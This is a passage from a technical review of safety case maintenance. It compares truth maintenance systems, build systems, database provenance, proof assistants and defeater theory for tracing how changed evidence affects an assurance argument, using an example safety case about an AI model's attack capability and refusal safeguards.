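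Another approach is to record which types of change matter to each link. Suppose a claim describes what happens when a door is "open", and the designers add "stuck" to the possible states "open" and "closed". The claim still covers the same situation, so the engineer can leave it alone. If the claim described what happens when the door is "not closed", the new state would matter, because "not closed" would now include "stuck".

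The algorithm can also use the logic of a strategy. If a claim needs only one of its supporters, the claim need not be rechecked when one of them is in doubt, as long as another still holds.

Some revisions do not require a recheck. If the designers rename the redundant switch "Extra Switch" throughout, someone has to update the claims that mention it, but the new name cannot make those claims false.

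A change that strengthens the evidence does not necessarily need to be flagged as a problem. If tests used to show that a sensor was accurate 90% of the time and now show 100%, they still support a claim of 90% accuracy.

The last technique draws on ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D by how much rigour they need, with D the strictest, and sets rules for dividing a requirement between independent components. With the redundant switch, the designers could split a level C requirement into level B for the control unit and level A for the switch. Without the switch, the control unit has to meet level C alone. A program that applies these rules can report that the required level has changed even though the claim has not.

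Kokaly and colleagues estimate the reduction in effort from the first technique only. They assign 2 units of effort to a revision and 1 to a recheck, and count each term within a claim as a further revision. The elements marked "revise" are four claims, which contain 3, 3, 6 and 2 terms, and four evidence items. Another four elements need only a recheck. Without the technique, the total is 2 × (4 + 4 + 7 + 3 + 4) + 4 = 48 units. With finer links, only one term in each claim needs revision, and the total falls to 2 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4) + 4 = 28 units. The engineer still has twelve elements to deal with, but less to revise in each claim. The units are not measured hours, and Kokaly and colleagues left a trial on a large industrial example for later.

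The original algorithm is described as sound, meaning that it misses no affected element, but this can hold only if the links it receives are complete. The techniques also require someone to judge correctly, before any change happens, which types of change each link is sensitive to. A wrong entry can make the analysis miss a real impact rather than raise a false alarm.

The technique based on the logic of strategies would be risky in the example case because the developer offers E1 and E3 as individually sufficient for G1. If E1 came into doubt, the technique would not flag G1, and the developer could go on relying on E3 without anyone considering whether such indirect evidence can support G1 alone. Kokaly and colleagues recognise that losing a supporter can reduce confidence in a claim, but their algorithm treats claims as either true or false, and they leave confidence for future work.

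### How much existing methods automate

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviews 65 papers from the previous two decades, which describe 26 automated approaches. Fifteen detect only the elements that a change directly challenges. In the example case, such a tool might flag E1 but would leave the engineer to find G1 and G0. Eight also trace the effects through the argument. The remaining three avoid this tracing by regenerating the affected part of the argument from templates.

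Only two approaches quantify the impact of a change. One expresses every change as a change in the failure rates of hardware components, which would be no use for a language model. The other would calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but its developers don't explain how they would implement this.

The review classifies 17 of the 26 approaches as prone to false alarms, and those that avoid them tend to handle only specific types of change or system.

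Cârlan and colleagues also report that no approach handles changed contextual assumptions, so engineers have to check by hand every argument that depends on one. This is a serious gap for the example case, where both legs of the argument for G1 rely on A1. The finding is surprising because Kelly and McDermid's rules cover assumptions and their tool is one of the 26. The explanation may be that the tool can follow a changed assumption only after an engineer has noticed the change and crossed the assumption out. The review mentions a partial exception, a platform called AMASS that can update a component's recorded guarantees when contextual assumptions change.

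Cârlan and colleagues judged the approaches from publications, some of which gave little detail. They defined accuracy as freedom from false alarms and had no criterion for missed impacts. A tool that flagged nothing would count as accurate by this definition, so the review cannot show which approaches are safest to rely on.

Industry seems to use little of this work. Cârlan and colleagues describe safety case maintenance in practice as manual. Wei and colleagues cite a report that engineers assess the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes without any trace links.

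### What later tools have added

Some newer tools can detect that an argument needs additional claims, which Kokaly and colleagues' algorithm could not do. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three marks but builds arguments from templates with precisely defined logic. When a system model changes, the procedure first works down the argument, refilling the templates. If the model now has four alarm states and the argument covers only three, the procedure marks that step of the reasoning "revise". It then works up from the evidence, giving each claim the worst mark among whatever supports it and the reasoning that connects that support to the claim.

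Murphy and colleagues prove that if the top claim is marked "reuse", the updated argument still supports it. The proof relies on their definitions, including an assumption that a claim never loses its support if it does not refer to a system model. They tried the tool on part of an argument about a family of medical infusion pumps, after adding programmable infusions and changing the display. It found a new alarm that no claim covered and identified the existing pumps whose verification results needed rechecking. Murphy and colleagues wrote this small case themselves to demonstrate the method, and they call for a trial with industrial engineers.

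The procedure would be of little use in the example case. It marks any reasoning step written by hand, and everything below that step, as "recheck", so it would mark every element of an argument in ordinary language. The correction to E1 would not start the analysis, because the analysis begins with a change to a system model and M has not changed.

Other tools concentrate on the evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a program for automated driving systems that finds which part of an argument an update affects, then reruns verification only for the outdated claims and evidence. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes attaching tags to the argument and expressing each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula, so that an engineer can query for evidence that has become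 invalid. Its example is a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle. M's developer could express E2 this way, as a refusal rate that must stay at or above 98%, but the query would not show whether the 400 requests were well chosen.

Monitoring may help with changed assumptions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes indicators that engineers track while automated vehicles are in use. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the engineers look for the cause and may have to recalibrate the assumptions behind it. This could fill part of the gap that Cârlan and colleagues found, but it works only for assumptions tied to a measurable indicator. For A1, M's developer could watch for reports of users getting M to complete attacks that it failed in the tests. If a report were confirmed, the engineer would put a cross over A1 and follow the context rule to G1, E1 and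 E3.

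## Dependency tracking in reasoning programs, software builds and databases

Kelly and McDermid's rules depend on an engineer's judgement at every step. Programs in other fields record dependencies more exactly than a GSN diagram does. Truth maintenance systems track which conclusions of a reasoning program depend on which assumptions. Build systems identify which parts of a program to recompile after an edit, and some databases record how each row of a query result was derived. All three could automate some of the work of maintaining a safety case.

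### Truth maintenance

A reasoning program often has to guess. It may assume that a component works, draw conclusions from that, and later run into a contradiction. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes such programs as having two parts, a problem solver and a truth maintenance system (TMS). The problem solver contains the knowledge of the subject and makes the inferences. It passes each inference to the TMS as a justification, a record that certain statements together yield another. (GSN uses "justification" to mean something else.) The TMS treats the statements as symbols, without interpreting them, and calculates which of them currently have support.

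Doyle's 1979 system marks each statement "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A statement is in if it has a valid justification. Each justification has two lists of statements, an inlist and an outlist, and is valid when everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. Statements cannot support one another in a circle.

The example case needs four justifications:

- E1 and A1 give G1.
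- E3 and A1 give G1.
- E2 gives G2.
- G1 and G2 give G0.

If the developer marks E1 out, G1 stays in because E3 and A1 still support it, and G0 stays in too. If the developer marks A1 out instead, both justifications for G1 fail, so G1 and G0 go out while G2 stays in.

An outlist can include a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The developer could put "the attack scorer is faulty" on the outlist of the justification that leads from E1 to G1. That justification would hold until someone reported the fault, and then fail without anyone editing the argument. An outlist helps only with doubts that someone has thought to list.

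Doyle's system keeps one set of beliefs at a time. An engineer who wants to compare the case without E1 to the case without A1 has to switch between them, and de Kleer complains that there is no efficient way to switch.

### Labels that list what is enough for each claim

De Kleer's alternative attaches to every statement a list of the sets of assumptions from which it follows. He uses "assumption" for anything the program accepts as a starting point, so in the example case E1, E2 and E3 count as assumptions alongside A1. A set of assumptions is an environment, and a statement's list of environments is its label. The system keeps each label:

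- sound, so the statement follows from every environment in the label
- consistent, so no environment in the label leads to a contradiction
- complete, so any consistent environment that yields the statement contains one in the label
- minimal, so no environment in the label contains another.

To find out whether a statement holds, the program checks whether the statement's label contains an environment whose assumptions are all currently accepted.

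The calculation starts from the assumptions and works upwards:

1. Give each assumption a label that contains only itself.
2. For each justification, take one environment from each statement it uses and merge them. Repeat for every possible combination.
3. Pool the results from all the justifications for the same statement.
4. Delete any set that contains another set in the pool or a known contradiction.
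5. If a label has changed, recalculate the labels of the statements that depend on it.

For the example case, this gives:

L(G1) = {{E1, A1}, {E3, A1}}

L(G2) = {{E2}}

L(G0) = {{E1, A1, E2}, {E3, A1, E2}}

If the developer withdraws E1, G0 still holds because the environment {E3, A1, E2} remains. Both environments contain A1, so withdrawing it leaves G0 without support.

The label also shows weak points before anything goes wrong. A1 and E2 appear in both environments for G0, so losing either would leave G0 unsupported, even if E3 still holds.

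These labels use only the links in the safety case, which omit the dependency of E2 on E1. Suppose someone adds it, so that G2 now needs both E1 and E2, with E2 standing for the refusal test apart from its source material. The labels become:

L(G2) = {{E1, E2}}

L(G0) = {{E1, A1, E2}}

The combination that uses E3 is now {E1, E3, A1, E2}. Step 4 deletes this set because it contains the other one. Withdrawing E1 now leaves G0 with no support. One missing link had made the argument appear able to survive the loss of E1.

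This new answer probably overstates the damage, because the scoring bug left the E1 transcripts intact. A label can only mark an item as accepted or withdrawn, but the developer has replaced one result with another. Someone has to decide whether "2 successes in 10" still justifies G1 and, if it does, enter a new justification. The TMS would accept either decision because it does not check what the symbols mean.

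### Doubting a step, tracing a fault and counting the cost

Sometimes the evidence is sound but the reasoning from it is doubtful. De Kleer makes a justification retractable by adding an assumption to it, which an engineer can later contradict. The developer of M could add S3, "professionals would have got further if M could often complete an attack", to the step from E3 to G1. Leaving aside the link between E2 and E1, the label of G0 is then {E1, A1, E2} and {E3, S3, A1, E2}. A reviewer can see from the label that, without E1, the case for release depends on S3.

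Labels can also help engineers find the cause of a failure. LOCAL, a program de Kleer discusses for troubleshooting electronic circuits, assumes that each component works. When its predictions contradict one another, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong, which narrows the search to a few components.

Suppose that after release, M completed the test attack in half of its attempts. G1 would be false, so if the steps of reasoning were sound, each environment in its label would contain something false. Either A1 would be false, or E1 and E3 would both be misleading. De Kleer's system would record the environments for G1 as "nogoods", sets whose members cannot all be true, and remove from every label any environment containing one of them. Belief-revision theory studies the separate problem of choosing which assumption to give up. An engineer would probably start with A1,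 since a single error there would explain the failure.

However, labels can become very long. If a claim needs 20 subclaims, and each has two argument legs with their own evidence, the claim's label contains 2²⁰ environments, or just over a million. Provan (1988) showed that, in almost all cases, the difficulty of finding all the minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. De Kleer had argued that the worst cases are hard to construct and that his system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions.

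A safety case with few alternative legs should cause no trouble, because a hundred evidence items that are all necessary form a single environment. When there are many alternatives, Doyle's system needs less memory because it stores only one mark for each statement.

### How build systems decide what to redo

A truth maintenance system can withdraw support from a conclusion, but it cannot rerun a test. Build systems turn source files into finished software and, after an edit, rerun the steps that the edit affects. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) compares several of them within a common framework.

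Their basic example is a program built from two source files, main.c and util.c, which share a third file, util.h. The compiler turns the source files into main.o and util.o, and a final step links these into main.exe. If a programmer edits main.c, the system must redo main.o and main.exe but can keep util.o. An edit to util.h affects both compilations, so the system must redo everything.

Mokhov and colleagues call a build system minimal if it runs each step at most once per build, and only when the step depends, directly or indirectly, on an input that has changed. A build is correct if it leaves the inputs unchanged and if rerunning any step on the current files would reproduce its stored output exactly.

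Correctness in this sense is a useful standard for evidence. Under it, anyone who repeated a test with the current model, harness and scorer would get the result that the safety case cites.

To detect changes, make compares files' modification times. A programmer can update a file's time without altering its content, which triggers unnecessary work. Other systems use content hashes. After each step, they store a trace containing the hashes of the inputs and output. Before the next build, they compare these with the current hashes and repeat the step if any input differs. Such a trace is an input manifest that a program both writes and checks.

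Mokhov and colleagues also count Excel as a build system, with formulas in place of build steps. If a user edits a formula, Excel recalculates the cell and everything that depends on it. Most software build systems track only the files that go into a step, not changes to the step's own instructions. A typical build system would therefore detect the repair to M's attack scorer only if the developer had listed the scorer as an input, as the manifest for E1 does.

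Some systems, including Google's Bazel, keep outputs in a shared store so that colleagues can reuse them. Such a store could save the developer of M from repeating an expensive test. If the developer replaced filter 2.0 and later went back to it, with everything else unchanged, a program could retrieve the earlier result of E2.

### Dependencies discovered while a step runs

An author cannot always list a step's inputs in advance. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of an archive of release documents. A text file lists the documents to include, so the build system must read that list before it can determine what the archive depends on. A makefile, where a programmer lists dependencies for make, cannot express this directly.

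Mitchell's build system, Shake, lets a step request more inputs while it runs. Shake records each request and uses the record in the next build. If someone adds a README file to the list of documents, Shake finds the new dependency when it rebuilds the archive. After that, editing the README also triggers a rebuild.

An evaluation harness could do the same by logging every file that a test opens. The log would have captured the missing link if a script had selected the 400 requests in E2 from the E1 transcripts. But people wrote those requests after reading the transcripts, so unless they opened them through a tool that kept a log, someone would still have to enter the link in the manifest. Even a log would show only that they opened the transcripts, not whether they used anything in them.

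### Stopping when the result is unchanged

Suppose a programmer adds a comment to main.c. The build system recompiles the file, but the new main.o is identical to the old one because the comment doesn't affect the compiled code. Shake and Bazel therefore don't rebuild main.exe. Mokhov and colleagues call this early cutoff.

In the example case, the developer repairs the scorer and rescores the ten stored transcripts. Two scores change, so the review has to continue beyond E1. If every score had stayed the same, the developer could have stopped there without anyone reviewing G1, G0 or E2.

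Engineers using Kelly and McDermid's rules do something similar when they decide to stop following a path. They usually have to predict whether a change will matter, whereas a build system redoes the step and compares the results. Redoing the step is safer where a program can do it.

Excel doesn't support early cutoff. When a cell changes, Excel marks every cell that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and those cells are hard to unmark if an intermediate value comes out the same. Searching the closure of a manifest has the same weakness, since any new version of the attack scorer would flag E2, even one that didn't change the E1 scores. The developer can avoid many of these false alarms by using the closure to find everything that might be affected, then working upwards from the change one item at a time and stopping wherever a result is unchanged.

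A program that compares only whether checks pass can miss important changes in the evidence. Suppose it reduces G1 to a check that the observed success rate is below 30%. Zero successes in 10 and 2 successes in 10 both pass, so if the result changed from the first to the second, the program would stop at G1 and nobody would reconsider G0, although its support had become weaker. Comparing the test results themselves would prevent this.

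Random variation is a further difficulty. E2 runs M at a temperature of 1.0, so repeating the test might give 3 misses instead of 2 even if the developer has changed nothing. Mokhov and colleagues note that their definition of correctness needs adjusting for steps that can give different answers. Shake partly solves this by letting users define when two results count as equal. M's developer might treat a new refusal rate as equal to the old one if it is within half a percentage point.

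The program should then compare each new rate with the one that reviewers approved. If it compared each rate with the previous run's, four successive half-point drops would take the refusal rate from 99.5% to 97.5%, below the 98% that G2 requires, without raising an alarm.

### Recording joint and alternative support in a database

A database answers a query by selecting and combining rows from its tables. The provenance of a row in the answer is the record of where it came from. A simple form of provenance lists all the rows that contributed, but *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows that such a list can hide an important difference.

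In their example, a query returns the rows (d, e) and (f, e), and the list for both is {r, s}. However, the query can produce (d, e) from r alone and (f, e) from s alone. If r is wrong, the query can still produce (f, e) but not (d, e), and a reader cannot tell this from the identical lists.

Green and colleagues replace the list with a polynomial. Multiplication means that the query used items together, and addition means that it had alternative ways of reaching the same row:

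(d, e): 2r² + rs

(f, e): 2s² + rs

The query reaches (d, e) in three ways. Two use r twice, and the third combines r with s. Deleting r means setting it to zero. The polynomial for (d, e) then becomes 0, so that row disappears, while the polynomial for (f, e) becomes 2s², so that row stays.

Substituting other values into the polynomial gives other information, such as how many copies of a row the answer contains. If the table contains five copies of r and one of s, the answer contains 2 × 5² + 5 × 1 = 55 copies of (d, e). Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the stored polynomial gives the same result as running the query on those values, so there is no need to rerun the query.

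The polynomial for the top claim in the example case is:

G0 = (E1·A1 + E3·A1)·E2 = E1·A1·E2 + E3·A1·E2

An item counts as 1 if the developer accepts it and 0 if the developer has withdrawn it. If the developer accepts every item, the total is 2, so there are two ways to support G0. Withdrawing E1 gives 0 + 1 = 1, and withdrawing A1 gives 0.

This matches the labels, but polynomials can keep more detail. If G2 depends on E1 as well as E2, the result is:

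G0 = E1²·A1·E2 + E1·E3·A1·E2

E1 is squared because the argument uses it twice, once as a test result and once as a source for the 400 requests. De Kleer's label omits both this repetition and the second term.

The same method works with probabilities if the variables stand for events, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Suppose the safety case contains only the recorded links, and E1, E3, A1 and E2 each have an independent 90% chance of being sound. Both terms for G0 need A1 and E2, so the chance that at least one term is sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 80%. An engineer who treated the terms as independent arguments, each with a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, would get 1 − 0.271², or about 93%. Real safety cases seldom include such probabilities, but an author who counts E1 and E3 as two independent arguments makes the same mistake.

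Green and colleagues developed the method for data sharing. They wanted to trace the effects of deleting data and to let users decide which data to trust based on its provenance. Both aims resemble those of safety case maintenance, but the method has two limitations in that setting.

The polynomials do not allow subtraction, so a new item can add support but never remove it. They therefore cannot directly represent a defeater, unlike Doyle's outlists and de Kleer's nogoods.

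The other limitation is that the author of a safety case has to decide, for every claim, whether the supporting evidence is jointly necessary or alternative. A database can construct its polynomials automatically because each operation in a query makes this distinction explicit. If the author wrongly records two jointly necessary tests as alternatives, the analysis will show the claim as still supported when one of the tests is no longer valid.

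### The Evidential Tool Bus on a self-parking car

The Evidential Tool Bus applies several of these ideas to safety arguments. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* describes its use with an automated valet parking system. The driver leaves the car in a designated zone, and the car plans a route to an empty space and parks itself. Its object detector uses machine learning, and an emergency brake responds to nearby obstacles. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while it is moving.

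Engineers write the argument as rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. Each rule states a claim and lists the subclaims that must all hold. For the top claim to hold, the requirements must be suitable, and the components and the overall system must be safe. The rules also name the inputs and outputs of each step, such as the requirements, the training data and the test reports. At the lowest level, a rule can call a verification or testing tool through a small program called a wrapper.

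The bus works through the rules from the top down and runs the tools they call. It either returns the full set of claims or identifies the step that failed. It stores the evidence files under hashes and keeps a table of the claims they support.

When an engineer changes the requirements, the bus analyses the rules to find the affected subtree of the argument. It always repeats the steps that use the requirements directly, including those that validate them and turn them into formal specifications. Steps that use only the resulting specifications, such as the checks on perception, planning and steering, may not need repeating if the specifications are unchanged. With this form of early cutoff, an engineer could reword a requirement without triggering new component checks, provided that its formal specification stayed the same.

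The paper's example seems incomplete. It lists the claim about the overall system as indirectly affected, but not the three claims beneath it, which concern scenario testing, security monitoring and run-time monitoring. The Datalog program passes the specifications to all three, so a change in the specifications should affect them too. This may be a mistake in the example rather than a fault in the software.

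The demonstration was also limited to integrating one testing tool, OpenSBT, which searches simulations for situations in which the car fails. The paper leaves integrating all the tools needed for a complete safety case to future work. It explains how the maintenance procedure handles a changed requirement, but it doesn't measure how much work the procedure saves or whether it misses any effects. Engineers still have to write and validate the rules by hand, which the paper describes as manageable for simple arguments but says may be harder for comprehensive ones.

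Treating a completed run as support for a claim has a more basic problem. OpenSBT outputs failing test inputs and simulation recordings. In the wrapper code printed in the paper, the program adds the claim to the database once the tool has run and its files are in place, without checking whether the failures undermine the claim. The paper acknowledges that it did not establish whether individual claims are valid or whether further failing tests exist.

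If a developer copied this arrangement for M, reran E1 and got 2 successes in 10, the program could still mark G1 as established because the run had finished. The wrapper needs an explicit pass condition, and someone has to justify that condition.

### What a program can redo in the example case

All of these methods need complete links. Truth maintenance and provenance also need someone to state which items are enough to support each claim, while build systems and the Evidential Tool Bus need steps that a program can run. Only parts of the example case meet these conditions.

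| Step | Can a program redo it? | What the developer can automate |
|---|---|---|
| Score the ten E1 transcripts | Yes, with the same result each time if the scorer is deterministic | Rescoring, and stopping if no score changes |
| Run the 400 requests in E2 | Yes, but the result may vary | The rerun, and a comparison with the approved result |
| Write the 400 requests | No, people wrote them after reading E1 | A warning to the people responsible when E1 changes |
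| Carry out the trial in E3 | No, it needs professionals to take part | A warning when M or the trial materials change |
| Infer G1 from E1 or E3 | No, it requires judgement | A label showing which claims depend on the inference |

The developer could use a build system for the scoring and the refusal test, and labels for the argument above them. Handing work over to people is the difficult part. When a source file changes, a build system can normally replace the old output within the same build. But if M changes, E3 may stay out of date until the developer has recruited professionals and repeated the trial. During that time, the safety case should show E3 as awaiting review, which neither "in" nor "out" describes.

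## How dependence in a safety argument differs from dependence in a proof

Truth maintenance systems and databases give exact answers about what depends on what, but only after someone has decided which items are enough to support each claim. In a formal proof, a program can check that decision as well. A program cannot trace changes through most of a safety case the way it can through a proof, even though a safety argument is laid out much like one, with claims resting on other claims.

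### What a proof assistant can list

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, a user can run a command that traces the proof through every lemma it uses, directly or indirectly. The command prints the axioms the proof depends on, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, but not the lemmas in between. Lean's *Axioms* explains that this tracking is automatic. A finished proof should normally depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones.

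The axiom list reveals faults that the theorem alone does not. A user who cannot yet prove a lemma can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and the editor will still put a double check mark beside any later theorem that uses the lemma. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that theorem's axiom list will include sorryAx. Users can also save the list they expect and get an error if an update to someone else's library adds an axiom. When a proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, which the kernel does not check, recent versions of Lean add a separate axiom for that calculation. A safety case built on this principle would list "attack scorer 1.0 marks transcripts correctly" among the premises of G1.

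The list of axioms describes only one proof, and another proof of the same theorem might need fewer. The list also omits any conditions in the theorem's statement. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a Lean user proved that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4, and the command that lists axioms reported none. The theorem is true but useless, because its condition never holds.

The same ambiguity affects A1, which the example case attaches to G1 as context. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* argues that the definitions of context in GSN allow several interpretations. A1 could be a condition inside G1, which would then read "if the test setup draws out M's full ability, M completes the attack in under 30% of attempts". If A1 were false, G1 would remain true but would no longer help G0. The author could instead be asserting A1 as a premise, and G1 would then lose its support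 if A1 were false. Kelly and McDermid's rules flag G1 on either reading, but the engineer who repairs the case needs to know which one the author meant.

### One theorem, several minimal sets of support

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes how to find the parts of a design that a proof needs. The method uses model checkers that can prove a property holds in every state a design can reach, and it treats the design as a set of equations. An inductive validity core is any subset of the equations that is enough to prove the property. The core is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough.

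Their opening example is a filter that combines each input with the previous output using some function f, takes the absolute value, and adds this to the previous output. The output is never negative, whatever f returns, so the minimal core leaves f out. Tracing dependencies backwards from the output would still reach f, because the output's value depends on it. Across the design models, such tracing reached a set of equations that was on average 406% larger than the core, or about five times its size. Kelly and McDermid's rules also follow links without considering the content of the elements, so they may raise false alarms on a similar scale, although results from design models can't establish the rate for safety cases.

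A property can have more than one minimal core. Suppose a system has two switches that both start on, and the design keeps each one on. The equation for either switch is enough to prove that at least one switch is on, so this property has two minimal cores with nothing in common. Minimal cores resemble the environments in de Kleer's labels, but the program finds them from the content of the design, while a label depends on the links an author has entered.

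Ghassabani and colleagues generated 13 cores for each model using different tools and settings, then measured how much each pair differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average difference was 0.026, but the largest was 0.878. A core therefore shows one set of equations that is sufficient for a proof, but an equation is necessary only if it belongs to every minimal core.

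Engineers can use a core to tell whether a change requires rechecking a property. If the change leaves every equation in the core alone, the property still holds and needs no recheck. If the change alters one of them, the property may still hold because of another core, so someone has to run the checker again. The faster algorithm for finding cores added about 17% to the proof time on average with the best-performing solver, and its cores were about 21% larger than minimal ones. Removing equations one at a time and repeating the proof guarantees a minimal core, but it had not finished after an hour on 19 models.

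### A failed proof leaves the question open

Model checkers of this kind prove a property by induction. They show that it holds at the start and that no step from a state where it holds can break it. The second part can fail even when the property is true. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 never equals 3, but the induction fails because a counter at 1 would satisfy the property and then reach 3 on the next step. If the checker first proves that the counter is always even, which rules out 1, the induction succeeds.

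Failures like this are common. K-induction, a standard method, could not determine whether the property held for 172 of the 476 models that Ghassabani and colleagues used.

Likewise, withdrawing the evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false. If the developer of M lost both E1 and E3, G1 would have no support, but M might still complete the attack in fewer than 30% of attempts. The developer could not use G1 to justify the release, but a critic could not cite the lost evidence as proof that M was dangerous.

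### Support comes in degrees

In Lean, a lemma either has a proof or does not. Evidence in a safety argument can support a claim more or less strongly. The corrected E1, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, still favours G1, but less strongly than 0 in 10 did.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way of building assurance cases, and part of it concerns the weight of evidence. They ask how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation, the counterclaim. One measure they discuss is

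(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

As a rough illustration, let true success rates of 10% and 40% represent G1 and its negation. Zero successes in 10 attempts then scores 0.97, and 2 successes in 10 scores 0.23. The link from E1 to G1 is the same in both cases, and both observed rates are under 30%, but E1 loses most of its weight in the second case. Other choices of rates would give different scores. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and think judgements such as "low" and "high" provide much of the benefit.

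### New information can defeat a conclusion

Ghassabani and colleagues prove that a core remains a core when equations are added to it. The same holds for proofs in general, since a theorem that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Even adding a false axiom to Lean removes no theorems, though it lets users prove false statements such as 2 = 5.

Suppose the developer of M corrects E1 and then runs 20 more attempts with the same setup, and M succeeds in 8. M has now succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts, or 33%. E1 is still an accurate record of its own ten attempts, E3 is unchanged, and A1 may well be true. The argument has lost none of its premises, but G1 now looks more likely to be false than true.

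The philosopher John Pollock called this a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. A tracing method that starts from changed elements will not find it, because no element has changed. Someone has to recognise that the new result is relevant to G1 and add it to the case.

### A step can fail while its premises hold

Pollock's other type, the undercutting defeater, is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. In his best-known example, an object looks red but turns out to be under red light. Its appearance then no longer supports the conclusion that it is red, although it may still be red.

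E3 could fail in this way. Suppose the developer learns that most of the professionals in the trial could already complete the task without M. The report that they got no further with M would still be accurate, but it would be little evidence of what M can do, because most of them didn't need its help. This cannot happen in a formal proof, where the conclusion is true if the premises are true and the kernel is right to accept the step.

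Bloomfield and Rushby use the term more broadly and include evidence that is merely insufficient, such as too few tests. One of their examples closely resembles the scoring bug. In it, a reliability claim rests on random tests, and a program called an oracle judges whether each outcome is correct. The engineers validated the oracle on an earlier version of the system, and the requirements have changed slightly since then. The validation did not test how the oracle handles the changed requirements. A developer who had checked attack scorer 1.0 only on transcripts from an older model would have the same problem with E1.

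### Claims that nothing is missing

Many safety arguments divide a claim into parts and argue each part separately, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Murphy and colleagues give the exact condition. An author can show that something holds for every member of a set S by showing that it holds for every member of the sets X₁ to Xₙ, provided that S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ. When S is a list of states in a design model, a program can check that the sets cover it.

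There is no complete list of a real system's hazards. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* discusses the common argument that engineers looked for hazards adequately and manage all those they found, so all hazards are under control. An accident involving a hazard they missed would refute the conclusion. Changing the premise to "engineers have identified all hazards" makes the logic valid, but it is then uncertain whether the premise is true.

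Suppose somebody shows that M writes messages that persuade employees to hand over their passwords. This could lead to a serious cyberattack, but the example case covers only the test attack and requests that the safeguards should refuse. Every element of the case may still be correct, so an engineer has nothing to mark as wrong. The author could have given the engineer something to mark by stating that the test attack and the request set together represent every serious way M could help an attacker.

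The evidence for that claim would have to be a search that found no other way. Such evidence can be sound, as in Graydon's example of a householder who looks into her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. The strength of such a conclusion depends on the quality of the search, and searching for ways to misuse an AI model is much harder than checking a garage for a car.

### Two legs with a hidden common cause

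When a theorem has two proofs, it doesn't matter whether they share a lemma, because one valid proof is enough. A safety case may have a second argument leg in case the first is wrong, so the second leg's value depends on whether both would be wrong at once.

Suppose the server that ran M for both E1 and the trial in E3 cut off long replies. That fault alone might have made M do badly in both. An engineer who found the fault in E1's records would cross out E1 and could then decide that E3 still supported G1. To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to notice that the fault also makes A1 false, which is linked to both legs, or know that the trial used the same server. The diagram doesn't show that the fault makes A1 false or that the server was shared. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest probability models for evidence items that are not independent, but people still have to identify what the items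 share.

### Reviewers judge the whole case

A proof is valid if every step is valid. Murphy and colleagues prove a similar result for their formal safety cases: the top claim follows if every evidence item is adequate and every step is sound.

Reviewers can accept every step of a safety argument and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose E1 goes from 0 to 2 successes, a rerun of E2 finds 6 misses in 400 instead of 2, and a second look at E3 shows that a few of the professionals did slightly better with M. Each claim still passes its own test, because the observed rate in E1 is under 30%, the refusal rate is 98.5%, and the average result of the trial has not changed. But a reviewer who sees all three changes together might reasonably refuse to accept G0, because every margin has shrunk. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies logic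 programming to Assurance 2.0 cases, likewise maintains that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

Reviewers also need the whole case to judge a single item. Graydon points out that whether evidence is good enough depends on what would happen if the claim were false. Missing the same 2% of requests could be tolerable if the model writes poor attack code but unacceptable if it writes good attack code.

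### Should people forget a conclusion when its reason goes?

Philosophers disagree about how beliefs should change. On a foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. On a coherence theory, a person may keep beliefs that fit together, regardless of what first led to them.

Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in *Change in View* (1986) with a story about a wrong test result. Karen's aptitude scores show talent for music and little for history, although she has done well in history and badly in music. She concludes that her history course must have been easy. Then she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. Under a foundations theory, she must give up that conclusion. Harman objected that people rarely keep track of their reasons, so under such a theory they would have to abandon much of what they believe. But he accepted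 that people should give up a belief once they realise their reasons for it were bad.

Jon Doyle, who built the 1979 truth maintenance system, replied in 1992 that the two approaches differ less than they seem. A program that records reasons can also try to keep as many beliefs as possible. He thought recording reasons was the most direct way to implement a coherence theory on a computer.

Harman's objection has less force for safety cases, which exist to preserve reasons that people would forget. His exception applies whenever a manifest shows that a claim depends on a bad result. But reviewers may still think the way he describes. Those who approved G0 in April may go on believing it after E1 changes, and they may be right, perhaps because M has been in use for months without trouble. If so, they should add that experience to the case as evidence so that others can challenge it.

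### Assurance 2.0

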